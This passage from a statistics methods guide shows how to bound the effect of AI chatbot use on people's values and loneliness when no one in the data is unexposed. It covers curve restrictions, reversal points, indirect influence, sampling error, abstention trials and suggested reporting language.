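effect of 10 hours = 4 + g

The restrictions bound the effect only by limiting g. If more use never lowers the score, g is at least 0 and the effect is at least 4. If returns also diminish, the first two hours each add at least the half point that each later hour adds, so the effect is at least 5. If returns increase instead, the first two hours add at most half a point each, so the effect is between 4 and 5.

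Assuming diminishing returns does not by itself give a useful upper limit on g. To get one, the researcher can cap the average slope below 2 hours at, say, three times the observed slope. The cap is then 1.5 points per hour, so g is at most 3 points over the 2 hours.

| Restriction | Score at zero | Effect of 10 hours | Which of the five earlier curves satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use never lowers the score | 0 to 51 | 4 to 55 | All except the non-monotone one |
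| Also, returns diminish | 0 to 50 | 5 to 55 | Linear, steep early rise, any-use jump |
| Instead, returns increase | 50 to 51 | 4 to 5 | Linear, threshold |
| Returns diminish, slope capped at three times | 48 to 50 | 5 to 7 | Linear |

### Defending a restriction

A researcher can support the assumption of monotone response by showing that light and heavy users do similar things with AI, since a change of purpose is a likely cause of a reversal in the curve. Manski's version of the assumption requires every person's curve to be monotone. The four ranges require only the average curve to be monotone, so AI can make a few people less likely to succeed, provided that gains among others outweigh those losses at every dose.

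Economists commonly assume diminishing returns, but the invented means lie on a straight line between 2 and 10 hours. Evidence for the assumption would have to come from elsewhere, such as the experiment on weekly conversations suggested earlier. A researcher who makes the assumption can claim an effect of at least 5 points without ruling out a jump at zero, because such a jump is an extreme case of diminishing returns.

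Increasing returns suit outcomes that change only with regular use, such as a habit of leaving decisions to a chatbot. The average curve also has this shape when people's thresholds vary between zero and 2 hours.

The cap of three times the observed slope needs to be justified separately, because the upper limit depends on it. Raising the cap to five times would raise the limit from 7 points to 9. Smoking provides a rough benchmark. In the studies that Hackshaw and colleagues combined, men's risk of heart disease rose 3.8 times as fast per cigarette between none and 5 a day as between 5 and 20. The ratio was 2.1 for heart disease in women, 2.6 for stroke in men and 1.8 for stroke in women. A cap of three would have been too low for one of these four outcomes, heart disease in men. A researcher who has no better evidence than this should also report the range under a higher cap.

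### Finding the assumption that reverses a conclusion

The researcher can also start from a conclusion and ask what g would have to be to overturn it.

| Conclusion | It fails if the first two hours |
|---|---|
| AI raises scores at 10 hours a week | lower the score by 4 points or more |
| AI raises the average user's score | lower the score by 2 points or more |
| AI raises scores at 2 hours a week | do not raise the score |
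| 10 hours a week adds at least 6 points | raise the score by less than 2 points |

To overturn the first conclusion, the first two hours would have to lower scores by 2 points each, four times as fast as later hours raise them. Few people would believe that without a specific reason. The last conclusion is much more fragile because it fails at a value of g in the middle of the range from 1 to 3. Someone who would act only on an effect of 6 points therefore can't tell whether to act.

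The assumption that the means are causal has a reversal point too. Yu's proposed limit on selection on gains, applied earlier, allows a causal slope of 0.25 to 0.75 points per hour. With diminishing returns and the cap of three, the effect is 2.5 to 3.5 points at the lower slope and 7.5 to 10.5 at the higher one, so the range widens from 5–7 points to 2.5–10.5. The effect would be zero only if the causal slope were zero, which would require differences between the people to explain the entire 4-point difference.

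### Adding indirect influence

The whole-society effect requires a second sensitivity parameter, r, which is the number of points by which that effect exceeds the own-abstention effect. The grid below is for a person at 10 hours and assumes r is the same for everybody.

| Points added by the first two hours (g) | Own-abstention effect | Whole-society effect, r = 0 | Whole-society effect, r = 2 | Whole-society effect, r = 6 |
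|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

Better evidence about small doses would narrow the choice of row, but not of column. The figures 2 and 6 come from earlier illustrations because nobody has measured r for values, and r could even be negative.

If heavy users mostly know other heavy users, indirect influence also lowers the own-abstention effect. In the earlier example of sorted contacts, a 10-hour user's contacts average 7.2 hours and a 2-hour user's average 4.8. If each hour of contacts' average use adds half a point, contacts account for 1.2 points of the 4-point difference between the two users. The remaining 2.8 points come from the eight-hour difference in their own use, or 0.35 points per hour. On a straight line, the own-abstention effect for the 10-hour user is 3.5 points instead of 5, and the whole-society effect is 3.5 +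 0.5 × 7.2 = 7.1 points.

### Sampling error at both ends

The ranges so far treat the three means as exact. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15, the 4-point difference between the 2-hour and 10-hour groups has a standard error of 0.67. The limits of 5 and 7 are 1.25 and 1.75 times that difference, so their standard errors are 0.84 and 1.17. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors widens the range from 5 to 7 to 3.4 to 9.3. With 10,000 people in each group, the range would be 4.5 to 7.7. A larger survey would bring it closer to 5 to 7 but never make it narrower.

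Sampling error can also make a range too narrow. Under diminishing returns, a line through any two of the groups gives an upper limit for the score at zero, and the researcher would keep the lowest of the three limits. In the population, all three lines give 50 at zero. In a sample, the limits vary and the lowest tends to fall below 50, which makes the minimum effect look larger than 5 points. Okumura and Usui, whose bounds also use the highest or lowest of several estimates, used three methods to correct this bias.

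### Designs that add evidence near zero

A narrower range requires data on people with little or no exposure.

| Design | Who supplies the zero | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised small doses | New users assigned to none | The curve below 2 hours | Small effects need large samples |
| Delayed access | People still waiting | The first months of use | They can get AI elsewhere |
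| Assigned abstention | Users who agree to stop | The effect of stopping | Past influence remains |
| Outcomes recorded before adoption | Everybody, at an earlier date | How people change after starting | Other things change too |
| Outages and bans | Everybody affected, at once | The effect of stopping together | Outages are short, and bans have reasons |

The most direct way to estimate g is to assign new users to doses between zero and 2 hours a week. If the curve is a straight line, 2 hours a week adds 1 point. An experiment would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, or about 1,300 if everyone had filled in the same questionnaire beforehand and the two scores correlated at 0.8. Detecting the quarter of a point from half an hour a week would take 16 times as many people.

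Researchers have already run small-dose experiments on outcomes that change quickly. Digital Trends' *This study made me rethink how I use AI* reports on three randomised experiments in which people solved maths or reading problems with AI for about ten minutes and then lost access to it. Afterwards, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked without AI. Researchers can also enforce zero AI use during a single session by supervising participants, which would be impossible over a year. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), two proctors in each computer lab watched for students who used AI when the rules forbade it.

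An experiment lasting weeks can still include a group with no assigned chatbot. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which some students texted with a chatbot, some texted with another student, and some kept a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, though the chatbot had improved students' mood.

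The largest recent trial added AI use to whatever people were already doing. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). The conversations made people lonelier, less satisfied with life and more likely to eat dinner alone.

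This result applies only to extra use, because the comparison group could use AI as much as it liked. But the researchers recorded everyone's AI use at the start, so they could repeat the comparison among people who had never used it. That would test a small randomised dose starting from zero. Their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), does not list prior AI use among its subgroups.

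Delayed access works when an institution introduces AI in stages, preferably in random order. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Students at colleges still waiting for it had never used the site, and neither had most of their classmates, so comparing colleges also captures influence among classmates. But anyone can now use a free chatbot, so an employer or university that delays its own accounts delays only part of people's AI use.

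Recording outcomes before people adopt AI takes few resources, but researchers have to start collecting data early enough. A survey could follow young teenagers as they start using AI at different ages. If parallel trends hold, those who haven't started yet would show how much scores change with age alone.

Outages and bans take AI away from a person and their friends at the same time. But an outage of a few hours is too short to affect values, and people can switch to another chatbot. A ban may last longer, but governments and schools impose bans for reasons that may relate to the outcome, such as concern that people are already changing.

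### Trials that take the technology away

The Facebook and Instagram experiments are the main precedent for assigning people to abstain. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for only the first week, so both groups deactivated and differed only in how long they stayed off and how much they were paid.

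The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Most of the time saved on Facebook, and all of the time saved on Instagram, went to other phone apps. The experiments therefore largely compare these platforms with other apps rather than with life offline.

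*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for AI between May and July 2026. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. The researchers could also detect ChatGPT messages sent from other devices, but they relied on participants' own reports for other assistants used on a phone.

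The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's. Its members also saw more people in person and reported more social support, while their emotional state and working time did not change detectably. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect on loneliness was larger among people with older accounts. This suggests that, for loneliness, how long ago someone started using AI may be a better measure of dose than their current hours of use.

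By the final survey, 86% of the two-week group remained, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The French researchers' plan includes a check for unequal dropout that also produces a range. The analyst removes the surplus from the group with more respondents, once by dropping its highest scores and once by dropping its lowest, to see how far the result could move. In the ChatGPT trial, the surplus is about 13.5% of the two-week group. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing that many from one end moves the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations, which is more than the effect itself. Adjusting for earlier loneliness would narrow this range. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for characteristics they recorded.

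Another trial, the University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, has finished recruiting. It involves periods with and without chatbots, a temporary blocking tool and five lab visits.

### What a few weeks without AI can't show

In the earlier example, a 10-hour user has gained 5 points from AI and loses half of them within six months of stopping. The person's score falls by about a quarter of a point after two weeks without AI and by 0.7 points after six weeks. Even if a trial measured these changes perfectly, a reader who took them for the effect of never having used AI would underestimate that effect by more than 4 points.

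A researcher who knew how quickly the influence fades could scale up the result, but estimating that rate requires a longer trial with repeated measurements. Some effects may not fade at all. For example, someone who chose a career on a chatbot's advice still has that career after two weeks without using it.

Abstaining from AI can also have effects of its own. Two weeks after participants were free to use AI again, those who had abstained for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They may have revived friendships during the break, and they also reported using AI less than the others. Someone who had never used AI wouldn't have had such a break, so the change during abstention is not simply the reverse of AI's effect.

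Abstaining alone also leaves a participant exposed to the influence of friends and colleagues who keep using AI, so the r points in the grid remain. Allcott and colleagues warn that their results might have been different if many users had deactivated at once. Even if a whole town gave up AI for two weeks, its residents would keep passing on what they had already absorbed from it.

Abstention trials also exclude people who refuse to stop. Participants in the social media experiments had agreed to stop for $25 a week, and those in the ChatGPT trial for $40. People who depend heavily on AI for their work would probably want more money. These trials are most useful for outcomes that respond within days, such as whom people ask for help.

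### Reading a flat gradient

If the three groups had all averaged 53, AI could still have affected how much people care about success. As Yu points out, a treatment that adds the same amount at every dose produces a slope of zero among the people who receive it. If the average score without AI were 46, each group would have gained 7 points on average.

If returns never diminish and more use never lowers the score, a flat gradient implies zero effect, because the first two hours can't add more per hour than later hours, which add nothing. If returns can diminish, a flat gradient is compatible with any effect from 0 to 53 points. Capping the slope over the first two hours at three times the observed slope would assume the answer, since three times zero is zero. The cap should be set in points per hour. With a cap of 1.5 points per hour, the effect of any observed dose is between 0 and 3 points.

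The ChatGPT trial shows how this might happen. Abstaining had nearly the same effect on loneliness for people who used AI more each day and those who used it less. If the same were true of never having used AI, comparing heavy and light users would show no effect, even though AI had made both groups lonelier. The evidence is weak, because participants estimated their own hours and the margin of error is nearly as large as the average effect.

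A gradient can also be flat because people misreport their hours, friends even out one another's views, or the people who care least about success use AI most. A flat gradient is stronger evidence of no effect if non-users with similar earlier scores also average 53, and if the gradient is still flat among people whose friends rarely use AI.

### What to report

A report on data like these should state:

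- how the researchers measured the dose, over what period, and whether former users and readers of AI search summaries count as zero
- the lowest observed dose, and how many people were near it
- whether the estimate is a gradient among users, an own-abstention effect or a whole-society effect, and for which users
- why the differences between groups might be causal, and how much of them could have existed before AI
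- each restriction on the curve, the reason for it, and the range of effects with and without it
- the assumption at which the main conclusion reverses
- the assumed amount of indirect influence, and where that figure came from
- sampling error at both ends of the range, and how many people dropped out
- how any non-users compared with the extrapolated value at zero

For the invented survey, with 1,000 people in each group, the wording might be:

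> We surveyed 3,000 people who use AI for 2, 6 or 10 hours a week. They averaged 51, 53 and 55 on a 100-point scale of how much they value personal success, a difference of half a point per hour. Nobody in the survey used AI for less than 2 hours. If the differences between groups are effects of AI, which we could not test, 10 hours a week raises a person's score by at least 4 points, provided that more use never lowers it. If each extra hour also adds no more than the one before, and the first two hours add at most three times as much per hour as later ones, the increase is 5 to 7 points (3.4 to 9.3 with sampling error). Our conclusion that 10 hours raises scores would be wrong if the first two hours lowered them by 4 points or more. These figures compare people's scores with what they would be if they alone had never used AI. We did not measure how other people's use affects scores, but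 if we assume it has added between 0 and 6 points to everyone's, the increase compared with a society without AI is 5 to 13 points, before sampling error.

If all three groups had averaged 53, the wording might be:

> Scores did not differ between light and heavy users. If the groups were otherwise alike, this suggests that going from 2 hours of AI use a week to 10 makes little difference. AI may still have an effect, because the first two hours may have changed all three groups equally. If each of those two hours adds 0 to 1.5 points, AI has raised users' scores by 0 to 3 points. This range leaves out sampling error and any influence from other people's AI use.
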